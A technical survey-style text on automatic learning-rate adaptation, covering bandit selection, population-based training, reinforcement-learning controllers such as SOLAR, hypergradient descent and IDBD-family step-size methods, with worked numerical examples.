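A designer can have the outer loop try several learning rates during training and keep what scores well, instead of deciding in advance how a good or bad result should change the rate. A bandit tries different rates on a single learner, while population-based training tries several learners, each with its own rate. A trained controller learns a rule for setting the rate by trying many decisions and seeing which ones lead to good scores.

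### A bandit on a single training run

Bandit algorithms are named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide the plays between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In LRRL, a system by Donâncio and colleagues, each machine is a learning rate. One of the sets they used for Atari video games contained 0.00003125, 0.0000625 and 0.000125, each twice the one before. LRRL trains a single agent. At the start of each round, which lasts one episode by default, the bandit picks a rate, and the agent uses it for every update in that round.

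The feedback $f$ for the round is the agent's average reward in that round minus its average over recent rounds. Reward tends to rise during training, so without the subtraction any rate the bandit picked late would look good.

The bandit algorithm is Exp3, which its inventors designed for payouts that change over time. It keeps a weight $w_k$ for each rate and draws rate $k$ with probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{w_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}$$

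After the round it updates the weights. A common form of the update, with forgetting, is

$$w_k \leftarrow \begin{cases} \delta w_k + \alpha\, f / p_k & \text{if the agent used rate } k \\ \delta w_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ determines how strongly the bandit reacts, and $\delta$, slightly below 1, makes old evidence fade.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$, as in the team's Atari experiments, and $\delta = 0.9$. The middle rate has a weight of 0.2 from earlier rounds and the others have 0. The bandit draws the highest rate, and the agent's average reward is 2.5, compared with a recent average of 2.0. The feedback is the difference, 0.5, so the weight of the highest rate rises to $0.2 \times 0.5 / 0.31 = 0.32$.

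| Learning rate | Weight before | Probability before | Weight after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003125 | 0 | 31% | 0 | 28% |
| 0.0000625 | 0.20 | 38% | 0.18 | 33% |
| 0.000125 | 0 | 31% | 0.32 | 39% |

If the average reward had been 1.5 instead, the highest rate's weight would have dropped to −0.32 and its probability to 25%.

Dividing by $p_k$ corrects for how seldom the bandit picks some rates. A rate with probability 0.1 gets feedback in a tenth of the rounds, but each piece counts ten times as much, so the expected change in its weight per round is $\alpha f$, the same as for any other rate. However, one lucky episode can greatly change the weight of a rarely used rate. Forgetting matters most when the agent stops improving. Feedback then stays near zero, the weights decay (by half in about seven rounds at $\delta = 0.9$), and the bandit goes back to drawing all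 the rates about equally often. So, unlike a decay schedule, it doesn't settle on a low rate at the end unless low rates keep producing better rewards.

In the first version of their Atari experiments, Donâncio and colleagues ran each configuration five times. LRRL outperformed the best single rate in two of six games and was competitive in the other four. It needs only one training run, while finding the best single rate out of five takes five runs. LRRL did worse than an ordinary agent in two of three games when RMSProp with momentum replaced Adam. The newest version adds experiments with robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, where LRRL also matched or beat tuned rates and standard schedules.

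The newest version also reports that LRRL still works when the candidates include rates that diverge on their own. The parabola with curvature 1 helps explain how. A learner that alternates between the diverging rate of 2.1 and the safe rate of 0.1 multiplies the size of its error by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 per pair of steps, so it converges, though slowly. The bandit does better than this even split because the diverging rate earns negative feedback, so the bandit comes to choose it rarely. Unlike the parabola, a neural network can suffer damage in one bad episode that later updates don't repair, and LRRL does not restore earlier parameters.

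Someone still has to choose the candidate learning rates, which the team names as the method's main limitation. Someone also has to choose the length of a round. Each round must include some parameter updates, or the feedback has nothing to do with the learning rate. Short rounds can also miss an action's consequences, which in many tasks appear only at the end of an episode. When the team tried longer rounds, the best length depended on the game.

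Methods based on regret balancing are an alternative to Exp3. *Learning Rate-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares six ways of selecting among learning rates within one run and finds that these methods adapt well as the best rate changes. Regret is the reward lost by not making the best choice. The methods estimate each candidate's regret and allocate turns to keep the totals about equal, so a poor candidate accumulates regret quickly and then gets few turns.

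### Populations of learners

Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced population-based training in 2017. It starts with a number of copies of the learner, each with its own random parameters and its own settings, and repeats four steps:

1. **Train.** Each copy runs the inner loop for a while at its own learning rate.
2. **Evaluate.** Each copy gets a score, such as its recent average reward or its validation score.
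3. **Exploit.** A copy with a poor score throws away its parameters and settings and takes those of a copy with a good score. In one common version, copies in the bottom fifth take from a random member of the top fifth.
4. **Explore.** The overwritten copy changes each setting it has just inherited, for example by multiplying it by 0.8 or 1.2 at random.

Each copy can compare its score with the latest scores of the others whenever it finishes a stretch of training, so the copies don't have to wait for each other.

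Suppose five agents score 70, 66, 64, 61 and 40. The best has a learning rate of 0.010 and the worst has 0.040. The worst agent copies the best one's parameters and learning rate, and a random perturbation changes the copied rate to 0.012. Its score is now also 70, although it has not yet made any updates at the new rate.

The important difference from a bandit is that exploit steps copy parameters as well as settings, so the score selects whole learners, including their learning rates. The agent with 70 points may have earned them through its current rate, a lucky starting point, a chance discovery in the environment, or a different rate that one of its ancestors had long before. Geneticists call this effect hitchhiking, in which a gene with no benefit of its own can spread because it sits next to a useful one. Anything else in the parameters that raises the score also spreads, including,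 in some experiments, learned behavior that alters the learner's own data.

Copying parameters also has advantages. A bad start or a diverged run wastes only the time until the next exploit step. Because the surviving learner passes through many rates during training, the population in effect searches for a schedule, which a comparison of constant rates cannot find.

The search is rather slow and slightly biased toward lower rates. Cutting a rate to a tenth takes 11 successive multiplications by 0.8 in a single lineage. The factors 0.8 and 1.2 also don't cancel, because their product is 0.96. If the scores carried no information about the rate, a typical rate would still fall to 36% of its starting value after 50 perturbations. Selection normally outweighs this drift, but a falling rate in a population's history doesn't prove that lower rates scored better.

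The main drawback of population methods is the compute they need, since every copy is a full learner. *ULTHO* (2025) compares its method with three population methods that each trained four agents for 25 million steps, or 100 million steps per method. With only four copies, the best score depends a lot on luck. *ULTHO* instead proposes a bandit that needs only a single run. Its choices are grouped by setting, such as the learning rate or the batch size, and each group holds the candidate values for that setting.

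### Early trained controllers

A controller receives a description of the training process as input, so it can learn that a rate of 0.01 does well when gradients are small and the loss is falling. Bandits and populations don't record these conditions, so they can learn only that 0.01 has done well recently.

In *Reinforcement Teaching*, Muslimani, Lewandowski and colleagues (2023) describe a reinforcement-learning agent, the teacher, whose environment is the training run of another learner, the student. The teacher's state describes the student, its action changes something about the student's learning, and its reward depends on how well the student performs. They argue that choosing a learning rate suits this approach because each rate affects what later rates can achieve, and the rate that lowers the next loss most may not lead to the lowest final loss. A full description of the student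 would include all its parameters, far too many for the teacher to process, so the teacher instead receives a summary of how the student responds to a set of inputs. The teacher learned to adjust Adam's learning rate during training, and this gave better results than the best constant rate.

Two earlier systems show the design choices. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Learning Rate Control*, trained a small network, the actor, to output the learning rate directly at every step. Its only input was the average loss on the current batch, though it had a memory of earlier steps. The reward was the fall in loss from one step to the next, $r_t = L_t - L_{t+1}$. These rewards have a convenient property when one adds them up over a run of $T$ steps:

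$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (L_t - L_{t+1}) = L_0 - L_T$$

The intermediate losses cancel in the undiscounted sum of rewards, so an agent that maximises this sum minimises the final loss. With discounting, they no longer cancel, and early progress counts for more. A second network, the critic, learned to predict the future sum, which let the actor take into account more than a single step.

The team also used different batches for the actor and the critic. If one batch produced an unusual gradient, a large step would look good on that batch but bad on the other, so the actor learned to choose low rates when gradients disagreed. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), the controller reached a lower final loss than Adam, RMSProp and several other methods, averaged over five runs. On MNIST, its loss did not fall especially fast at first.

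In *Learning an Adaptive Learning Rate Schedule*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2019) trained a controller that multiplied the previous learning rate by a factor. They considered it too unstable to output the rate directly, because good rates can be as small as a millionth and differ between tasks. The controller chose a new factor every 10 steps in runs of 1,000 steps. Its inputs were the training and validation losses, the current rate, and some statistics of the network's predictions and last layer. The reward came from validation loss. The controller learned only after each complete run, so it needed many runs before it performed well.

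The team kept a separate test set for the final comparison, which is necessary when validation loss is the performance signal. The controller raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.0% to 81.8% with one type of network, but only from 67.6% to 67.9% with another. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the gains were 1 percentage point and practically nothing. A controller trained on CIFAR-10 also worked on Fashion-MNIST without further training, and beat the best CIFAR-10 schedule there by about half a percentage point. All of these comparisons are with a stepwise decay schedule in very short runs, which is an undemanding baseline.

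But multiplying the previous rate lets errors compound. If the factors average 5% too high, the rate is about 130 times too high after 100 decisions, unless the controller detects and corrects the error. A trained controller also has settings of its own. *Learned learning rate schedules for deep neural network training using reinforcement learning* (2023) reports that the learned schedules had frequent, dramatic jumps in the rate, and that they depended on the controller's own learning rate and on how long it trained.

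### SOLAR: a controller that learns during language-model training

These controllers were trained on tasks where a training run takes little compute. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times just to train a controller. *SOLAR* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) therefore presents a controller that learns during the run it is meant to improve.

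Earlier attempts to adjust the learning rate by measured performance were brittle, in part because loss and gradient size are noisy and reveal little about the effect of any single decision. If the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.7 over 50,000 steps, the average fall per step is 0.000006. The loss on two successive batches can easily differ by 0.01, more than a thousand times as much, because they contain different text. A controller also has to try unusual rates to learn anything, and a slightly bad rate can slow learning for thousands of steps without any visible trouble, while an overly high one can wreck the run within a few steps.

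SOLAR's answer is to leave most of the job to an ordinary schedule. The schedule gives a base rate at each step, and the controller only adjusts it:

$$\eta_{t,g} = \eta^{\text{base}}_{t} \, e^{\alpha_t a_{t,g}}$$

The index $g$ refers to a group of parameters, usually a single weight matrix or vector, so a model with a billion parameters has 219 groups, each with its own learning rate. The action $a_{t,g}$ lies between −1 and 1. The scale $\alpha_t$ rises from 0 to 1.3 over the first tenth of training, so the controller has little effect early on, when it has learned nothing. After that, each group's rate can range from 27% to 367% of the base rate. Each adjustment is applied to the scheduled rate, not to the previous adjusted rate, so if a controller sets rates 5% too high on average, the error stays at 5% instead of compounding.

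The controller is a small neural network that receives ten numbers for each group. Four describe the whole run: its progress, the loss, how much the loss has fluctuated over the last 20 steps, and whether a short-term average of the loss is above or below a long-term one. The other six describe the group: its base rate, the size of its gradient, the latest change in that size, the size of its parameters, its depth in the network, and the previous action. The controller draws each action at random around a learned value and updates itself every 50 steps with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can shift the probabilities.

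The reward for group $g$ has three parts:

$$r = 20 \ln\frac{L_t}{L_{t+1}} + 2\,\frac{\bar L - L_{t+1}}{\bar L} - (q_g - 1)$$

where $\bar L$ is the long-term average loss and $q_g$ is the group's gradient size divided by its own recent average. If the loss falls from 3.00 to 2.97, the long-term average is 3.03 and the gradient is 10% above its trend, the parts are 0.20, 0.04 and −0.10, for a total of 0.14. If the gradient is more than three times its average, the controller loses another 20 points. The third part also rewards the controller for shrinking gradients when the loss has not improved, but that reward cannot last, because the average soon follows the gradient down.

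The controller discounts rewards by $\gamma = 0.99$ per step, so a consequence 100 steps later counts for 37% of its full value, and one 1,000 steps later for 0.004%. Runs last 11,000 to 100,000 steps, so long-term effects have almost no influence on the controller. This is a good reason to leave the overall rise and fall of the learning rate to the schedule.

The last safeguard is a circuit breaker. If the loss exceeds 1.5 times its recent average, the controller receives a penalty of 100 and updates itself immediately. The language model then returns to its last safe checkpoint, but the controller keeps what it learned from the failure. No run in the main comparison triggered the breaker. Shang and colleagues tested it by widening the range of actions until the loss spiked, and the restored run finished without another severe spike.

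### How well SOLAR works

The main experiments used models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on web text and evaluated by their perplexity on validation text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better. The table shows the results with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

| Method | 60 million | 130 million | 350 million | 1 billion |
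|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine schedule | 30.49 | 24.52 | 18.31 | 16.52 |
| Constant rate, then a late decay | 29.80 | 23.96 | 18.75 | 16.29 |
| AutoLRS | 31.46 | 25.02 | 20.07 | 19.08 |
| SOLAR, learning during the run | 28.92 | 22.79 | 17.23 | 14.83 |
| SOLAR, trained at 60 million, then frozen | – | 22.41 | 17.37 | 14.63 |

The 10% improvement at a billion parameters is large for a change that affects only the learning rate, and a second run reproduced it. With Muon, a newer optimiser, the gain was 4%. SOLAR also improved two models that use only part of their network for each token, though the team ran each method only once on the larger one, which had 3 billion parameters.

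AutoLRS, a 2021 method, is a purer form of trial and error. It saves the model, trains briefly at each of ten candidate rates, forecasts the result of continuing at each, then restores the saved model and trains at the rate with the best forecast. Each trial lasts a tenth as long as the stretch of training it guides, so ten trials double the compute. AutoLRS did worse than the plain cosine schedule at every size.

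Some experiments removed parts of SOLAR from the 130-million-parameter run. A controller that multiplied the previous rate, as in the 2019 system, and set one rate for the whole model ended at a perplexity of 27.09, clearly worse than the cosine schedule without a controller, which averaged 24.50. Tying the same controller to the schedule and limiting its actions lowered perplexity to 23.74, and setting a separate rate for each group lowered it further to 22.87. An untrained controller, which makes roughly random adjustments, ended at 25.04. Exploration therefore raises perplexity, and the controller has to make up for that increase before it improves on the schedule.

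The team also tested whether the benefit came from responding to the run or only from finding a better schedule. They recorded every rate SOLAR used in one run and replayed those rates in another run with a different random seed. The replay reached 23.94, compared with 24.41 for the cosine schedule and 22.95 for a live controller. About a third of the gain therefore came from the recorded rates and the rest from feedback. This is unusually direct evidence that closed-loop control can be worth the effort.

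That feedback also corrected a badly chosen base rate. When the team doubled the base rate, training diverged with both the cosine schedule and the replay. A frozen controller responded by lowering rates much more often and finished at 22.68, almost as well as with the right base rate.

The frozen controller did better than the one that learned during the run in five of six comparisons. It had already trained on five complete runs of the smallest model, so it didn't spend the early part of the new run exploring. After training on only one run, it would have reached 23.26 at 130 million parameters, compared with 22.41 after five (lower is better). On a different collection of text, the controller that learned during the run did better, at 12.99 against 13.21. Training on earlier runs seems to help as long as the new run resembles them.

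In one stress test, the team doubled the range of actions for the controller that multiplied the previous rate. The average rate gradually rose to 5.7 times the schedule's, and the run finished at a perplexity of 79.58. The circuit breaker would not have detected this failure because the loss never jumped. This was a single run with a deliberately risky controller, but the team had warned about this kind of silent failure.

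All these models are small by current standards, and the billion-parameter one was trained on only 13 billion tokens. SOLAR also uses a base rate that the team found by ordinary search. At a billion parameters, that search took 228 hours, compared with 57 for a complete training run. Because the controller tolerates a wrong base rate, the results suggest that a much shorter search would be enough, which would save more time in practice than anything else reported.

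### Cost, delay and what the score selects

| Method | Extra compute | Wait for feedback | What the score selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRRL | Very little | One episode | The rate for the next round |
| AutoLRS | About as much again as the run itself | A short trial of each rate | The rate for the next stretch |
| Population-based training | A full learner for every extra copy | One stretch of training | Parameters and settings together |
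| The 2019 controller | Many complete runs beforehand | 10 steps for a reward, a full run for an update | The controller's rule |
| SOLAR | About 1% of the run, plus any practice runs | One step for a reward, 50 for an update | The controller's rule |

A short wait before measuring a rate's effect gives the outer loop more measurements per run, but each is noisier and captures less of the rate's eventual effect. LRRL can make thousands of decisions in the time a population needs for a few rounds of copying. SOLAR makes a decision for every group at every step, which is workable only because the schedule limits the effect of each decision.

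The last column matters most if the score is misleading. LRRL then runs some episodes at the wrong rate, and the updates from those episodes remain, but the bandit never selects between versions of the agent. A controller can learn a faulty rule from the score, and if someone freezes and reuses it, the fault affects other runs. Population-based training overwrites a learner that may have been better with one that only scored better. After a few rounds, every surviving copy may descend from a learner that was copied by mistake, and the parameters that could have corrected the mistake will have been overwritten.

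## Adjusting the learning rate by gradient descent

Bandits, populations and controllers evaluate a learning rate by using it and waiting for a score. If the loss is a smooth function of the parameters, the outer loop can skip this wait, because the gradients that the inner loop already computes show whether a slightly higher rate in the last update would have led to a lower loss. The outer loop can then move the rate slightly in the better direction after every update, just as the inner loop moves the parameters.

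### The product of successive gradients

Write $g_t$ for the gradient $\nabla L(\theta_t)$. The last update was $\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, g_{t-1}$, so a slightly higher $\eta$ would have moved the parameters slightly further along $-g_{t-1}$. By the chain rule, the effect on the new loss is

$$\frac{d L(\theta_t)}{d\eta} = g_t \cdot \frac{d\theta_t}{d\eta} = -\,g_t \cdot g_{t-1}$$

The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. To lower the loss, the outer loop moves $\eta$ against this derivative, known as the hypergradient:

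$$\eta \leftarrow \eta + \kappa\; g_t \cdot g_{t-1}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the outer loop's own learning rate (the outer rate). $\eta$ rises when successive gradients agree, because a longer step would have been better, and falls when they conflict, because the last step went too far.

On the parabola with curvature 1, the gradient is the error $x$. The table shows two runs with $\kappa = 0.1$, one with a low initial rate and one with a rate above the stability limit of 2.

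| | Initial rate 0.1 | Initial rate 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Error at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Error after the first update | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Product of the two gradients | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| New rate | 0.19 | 1.99 |
| Error after the second update | 0.729 | 1.089 |
| Product of the last two gradients | 0.656 | −1.198 |
| New rate | 0.256 | 1.870 |
| Error after the third update | 0.543 | −0.948 |

After three updates the error is 0.543, whereas a constant rate of 0.1 would have left it at 0.729. In the other run, one adjustment brings the rate just under the limit, and the error shrinks from then on.

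If the first run instead starts with an error of 10, both gradients are ten times as large, so their product is 100 times as large and the rate jumps from 0.1 to 9.1. The next update overshoots, taking the error to −72.9. The next adjustment changes the rate to −56.5, and because the rate is negative, the learner climbs the loss instead of descending it. The curvature and the best rate are the same as before, so a value of $\kappa$ that works on one problem can fail on another that differs only in its units.

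Baydin, Martínez Rubio and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, applied the rule to plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. The rule needs memory for only one extra copy of the gradient, and it considerably reduced the need to tune the initial rate by hand. *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2025) provides the first rigorous convergence theory and treats the choice of rate as an online learning problem. In such a problem, an algorithm makes a series of decisions, and the loss from each becomes known only afterwards. The goal is a total loss close to that of the best fixed decision.

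The rule accounts for only the next loss, which biases it toward low rates, and it gives every parameter the same rate. A much older algorithm avoids both limitations, at least for simple learners.

### IDBD: a separate rate for every weight

Richard Sutton introduced Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta (IDBD) in 1992 for linear learners, which predict a number by multiplying each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adding up the results. Each weight has its own learning rate $\eta_i$, which the algorithm stores as a logarithm $b_i$, and a memory trace $m_i$ that starts at zero. For every example, IDBD goes through five lines:

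1. $\delta = y^* - \sum_i w_i x_i$. The error $\delta$ is the target $y^*$ minus the prediction.
2. $b_i \leftarrow b_i + \kappa\,\delta x_i\, m_i$. The product $\delta x_i$ is the direction in which this example pushes weight $i$, and $m_i$ records how recent examples moved it. If the two have the same sign, the logarithm of the rate rises, and otherwise it falls.
3. $\eta_i = e^{b_i}$. This turns the logarithm back into a rate, which is always positive. Adding 0.1 to $b_i$ raises any rate by 10.5%, whether it was 0.5 or 0.0005.
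4. $w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta_i\,\delta x_i$. This is an ordinary gradient step, at the new rate.
5. $m_i \leftarrow m_i\,[1 - \eta_i x_i^2]^+ + \eta_i\,\delta x_i$. The trace fades a little and then takes in the latest update. The plus sign means that a negative value in the brackets becomes zero.

The trace in the last line estimates $dw_i/db_i$, which is how much the weight would differ now if the logarithm of its rate had been slightly higher all along. A higher rate would have enlarged the current update, which gives the term $\eta_i\,\delta x_i$. It would also have changed the weight before this example, and the current update would then have corrected a share $\eta_i x_i^2$ of that difference, so the trace fades by that share. IDBD ignores the effect of one weight's rate on the other weights, so its compute and memory grow no faster than Adam's as the number of weights increases.

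If a single weight starts at 0, the input is always 1, the target is 1, and $\eta$ and $\kappa$ are both 0.1, the first example leaves the rate unchanged because the trace is empty. The second raises it by 0.9%, and the third by another 1.5% as the trace builds up. A useless input lowers the rate, because an update that fits noise moves the weight away from its best value and later examples push it back.

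Degris and colleagues tested this with 20 random inputs. Fifteen had a true weight of 0. The other five had weights of +1 or −1, and every 20 examples one of the five switched sign, so a good learner had to hold 15 weights still and let five change quickly. IDBD did about as well as a learner that had the correct weights and rates for the 15 useless inputs from the start. Adam and RMSProp did slightly worse than plain gradient descent. They rescale each weight's rate by gradient size, but all 20 inputs vary equally and share the same error, so every weight gets practically the same rate. On the drifting-target problem, where RMSProp had moved the rate in the wrong direction, IDBD followed the best rate closely.

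The team then changed the size of the five useful weights to 0.1 and to 10. Across these versions, the best outer rate for IDBD shifted by five orders of magnitude, while the best learning rate for plain gradient descent did not change. Most of the shift follows from the second line of the algorithm. Both $\delta$ and $m_i$ grow in proportion to the targets, so targets 100 times as large make the change in $b_i$ 10,000 times as large.

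IDBD can also become unstable. *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* (Kearney, Veeriah and colleagues, 2019) explains that a long series of updates in one direction makes $m_i$ large, which makes the next change in $b_i$ large, and the rate grows exponentially with $b_i$. Sutton suggested limiting each change in $b_i$ to ±2 and putting a ceiling on the rates. A change of 2 still multiplies a rate by 7.4, so most of the protection probably comes from the ceiling. The user has to choose both limits for each new problem.

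### When the target depends on the learner's own predictions

Many reinforcement-learning agents learn to predict the return from each state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this without waiting for the episode to end. Let $V(s) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s)$ be the predicted return from state $s$, where the features $\phi_i(s)$ are numbers that describe the state. After the agent moves to state $s'$ and receives reward $R$, the error is

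$$\delta = R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent predicts a return of 10. It then receives a reward of 1 and predicts a return of 8 from the next state. The target is $1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$, of which 7.2 comes from the agent's second prediction, so the error is $8.2 - 10 = -1.8$.

Kearney, Veeriah and colleagues (2018), in *TIDBD*, adapted Sutton's algorithm to this setting. Their version uses the TD error and adds an eligibility trace $z_i$, a fading record of recently active features, which lets an error correct earlier predictions as well as the latest one. The main lines become

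$$\begin{aligned} b_i &\leftarrow b_i + \kappa\,\delta\,\phi_i(s)\,m_i \\ z_i &\leftarrow \gamma\lambda z_i + \phi_i(s) \\ w_i &\leftarrow w_i + \eta_i\,\delta z_i \\ m_i &\leftarrow m_i\,[1 - \eta_i\,\phi_i(s)\,z_i]^+ + \eta_i\,\delta z_i \end{aligned}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the eligibility trace fades. Javed (2021), in *Step-size Adaptation for TD(λ)*, compares this with an earlier version by Markus Thill that has $z_i$ in place of $\phi_i(s)$ in the first line.

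In TD learning, the error depends on the weights through both the prediction and the target. Its full derivative with respect to $w_i$ is $\gamma\phi_i(s') - \phi_i(s)$, but TD learning normally keeps only the second term and treats the target as fixed. Learning is usually faster with this shortcut, called a semi-gradient. But the updates no longer follow the gradient of a fixed loss, so agreement between successive updates is no longer good evidence that the weights are moving in the right direction.

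TIDBD can speed up divergence, as a known example with one weight shows. The feature is 1 in state $s$ and 2 in state $s'$, and the reward is always 0, so the correct weight is 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error on the transition from $s$ to $s'$ is $1.8w - w = 0.8w$. If the learner starts at $w = 1$ with a rate of 0.1, every update from this transition makes the weight 8% larger. These updates all have the same sign, so TIDBD raises the rate and the weight diverges faster. An agent that learns about its own policy would also learn from what happens after $s'$, which would pull the weight back down. The danger is greatest when an agent learns about one policy from data that another policy generated, because the corrective transitions may then be rare.

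Kearney and colleagues (2019) also derived a version that uses the full derivative to adjust the rate. In this example the full derivative is +0.8 instead of −1, so the rate would fall. That would slow the divergence, but the weight would still move in the wrong direction.

A small temporal-difference (TD) error is weaker evidence of accurate predictions than a small ordinary prediction error. If a task gives a reward only at the end, a learner that predicts 0 everywhere has a TD error of 0 on every step but the last, although all its predictions are wrong. Until the reward has affected earlier predictions, the outer loop has almost no information for adjusting the learning rate. A TD learner's targets also change as it improves, so it may need a higher learning rate later even in a fixed environment.

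TIDBD still worked fairly well in experiments. On a 5-by-5 grid, it improved on ordinary TD learning at every initial rate tested, provided the outer rate was also chosen well, though the improvement was modest at the best initial rate. On mountain car, a task in which a car has to get up a steep hill, the learner received ten random numbers alongside the car's position and velocity. The learning rate for a relevant feature grew, while the rate for an irrelevant one stayed near zero.

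The last test was to predict the position of a robot's gripper while people operated it. TIDBD outperformed ordinary TD learning and RMSProp when each eligibility trace was capped at 1. When the traces could accumulate, it did poorly at high $\lambda$. The comparison used the best settings found for each method, so it is better evidence of what TIDBD can achieve than of how easy it is to set up.

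### Limiting how much error one update removes

A method that seems stable can diverge after millions of steps. In *Meta-descent for Online, Continual Prediction*, Jacobsen, Schlegel and colleagues (2019) ran several algorithms on a drifting target for 3 billion steps. An extension of IDBD to neural networks diverged after 8,183,817 steps. Their own algorithm, AdaGain, which chooses rates that keep the update directions small rather than rates that lower the prediction error, matched the best rate throughout.

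Another approach is to work out in advance whether an update will overshoot. Suppose a linear learner updates its weights on one example and then makes the same prediction again. Substituting the new weights into the error gives

$$\delta_{\text{after}} = \delta\left(1 - \sum_i \eta_i x_i^2\right)$$

The sum is the effective step size, the share of the current error that the update removes. As with $\eta h$ on the parabola, a value above 1 overshoots and a value above 2 makes the error grow. The effective step size depends on all the rates together, so capping each rate separately is a clumsy safeguard. For example, with 20 inputs that all equal 1, a seemingly cautious rate of 0.1 for each input gives an effective step size of 2.

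Autostep, which Rupam Mahmood and colleagues introduced in 2012, divides all the rates by the effective step size whenever that size exceeds 1. In the example, every rate falls to 0.05 and the update removes the error exactly. To address IDBD's sensitivity to units, Autostep also divides each change in $b_i$ by a running estimate of how large such changes have been, so larger targets no longer produce larger changes. When targets are noisy, an update should remove only part of the error on each example, so the limit prevents overshooting but doesn't find the best rate.

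TIDBD's designers also used the effective step size informally. In the robot test, nine features were active at a time, each equal to 1, and they set the initial rate to 0.5/9, which makes the effective step size 0.5.

In TD learning, an update also moves the target. With a single rate $\eta$, the share of the TD error that it removes is

$$\eta \sum_i z_i\,\bigl(\phi_i(s) - \gamma\,\phi_i(s')\bigr)$$

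Dabney and Barto, in *Adaptive Step-Size for Online Temporal Difference Learning* (2012), derived an upper bound on the rate from this relationship. Their algorithm, AlphaBound, lowers the rate whenever it exceeds the bound. It has no outer rate to tune, and it outperformed Autostep and the other methods they tested, but its rate can only fall, which is a drawback when targets keep moving. The bound also limits the size of a step without correcting its direction. In the one-weight example above, the share is $\eta(1 - 1.8) = -0.8\eta$, so every update increases the error at any positive rate.

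SwiftTD, which Javed, Arsalan Sharifnassab and Sutton introduced in 2024, adjusts a rate for each feature much as TIDBD does, and also bounds the combined effect of these rates. In a neural network, the inputs alone don't determine the effective step size, so a 2024 method by Mohamed Elsayed, Gautham Vasan and Mahmood estimates it cautiously from the sizes of the error and the eligibility trace.

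Kim, Toulis and Laber (2025), in *Stabilizing Temporal Difference Learning via Implicit Stochastic Recursion*, build the limit into the update itself. They compute the current state's prediction with the new weights instead of the old ones, so the new weights appear on both sides of the equation:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,\bigl(R + \gamma V(s') - \phi(s) \cdot w_{\text{new}}\bigr)\,\phi(s)$$

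Solving for $w_{\text{new}}$ gives an ordinary TD update with a smaller rate:

$$\tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{1 + \eta\,\lVert\phi(s)\rVert^2}$$

Here $\lVert\phi(s)\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared features. With nine active features, a rate of 0.1 becomes 0.053, and the update closes 47% of the gap between the prediction and the old target. A rate of 10 becomes 0.11 and closes 99% of the gap. No rate can make the update overshoot the old target. The extra computation is negligible.

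Implicit TD learning has stronger guarantees than earlier methods. Kim and colleagues prove that it converges, and they bound its error after a finite number of steps for rates of the form $\eta_1/n^s$, where $n$ counts the steps. If $s$ lies between ½ and 1, the bound holds for any initial rate $\eta_1$ in any environment, provided an extra step caps the overall size of the weights. On a random walk with 11 states, ordinary TD learning worked with an initial rate of 10 but became very inaccurate at 30, while the implicit version worked with a much wider range of initial rates.

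The Autostep paper presented the method as free of tuning, but Kim and colleagues object that it needs small initial rates to avoid divergence, and that AlphaBound, another older method, can still diverge from a high initial rate. Their own method removes the search for a safe initial rate, but its rate follows a schedule and does not respond to performance. In the one-weight example, the weight would still grow with each update at a rate of 0.1, by 7.3% instead of 8%. For data from another policy, they provide an implicit version of a different algorithm that also corrects the direction of the updates.

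### MetaOptimize: counting later losses

A learning rate affects every later loss as well as the next one. Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Sutton (2024), in *MetaOptimize*, therefore choose rates to minimise a discounted sum of future losses:

$$F_t = (1 - \gamma) \sum_{\tau > t} \gamma^{\tau - t - 1} L_\tau(\theta_\tau)$$

The learner does not know future losses at time $t$, so MetaOptimize waits for them. When a new loss arrives, it computes how each earlier setting of the rate affected that loss, discounts the effects of older settings, and uses the total to adjust the current rate. The terms are the same as in the original sum, but MetaOptimize adds each one when the learner has the information to compute it. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the hypergradient rule from the start of this section, and IDBD is another special case.

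The full calculation includes the curvature of the loss and the effect of each rate on later rates. Both are expensive to track, so the versions that the team tested use a simpler memory. Leaving out weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, they amount to

$$m \leftarrow \gamma m + \Delta\theta, \qquad b \leftarrow b - \kappa\,\operatorname{sign}(m \cdot g_t)$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the latest change in the parameters and $b$ is again the logarithm of the rate. If the latest gradient shows that the loss still falls along the path the learner has been taking, $m \cdot g_t$ is negative and the rate rises. The team used $\gamma = 1$, which means that $m$ is close to the learner's total displacement since the start. Values down to 0.999 worked about equally well and lower ones worked worse, which supports the case for looking far ahead. But the simplification also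 drops the effect of each rate on later rates, which the team had presented as a key advance over earlier methods, so the experiments don't show whether that part helps.

Using only the sign of the product in the rule for $b$ solves the problem of units, because $b$ then changes by about $\kappa$ per step however large the gradients are, so one default outer rate, 0.001, was enough for all the experiments. At this setting, the learning rate can change by a factor of 2.7 in 1,000 steps and 22,000 in 10,000 steps. But the outer loop reacts slowly to sudden instability. If a run becomes unstable within ten steps, the loop can cut the learning rate by only 1% in that time.

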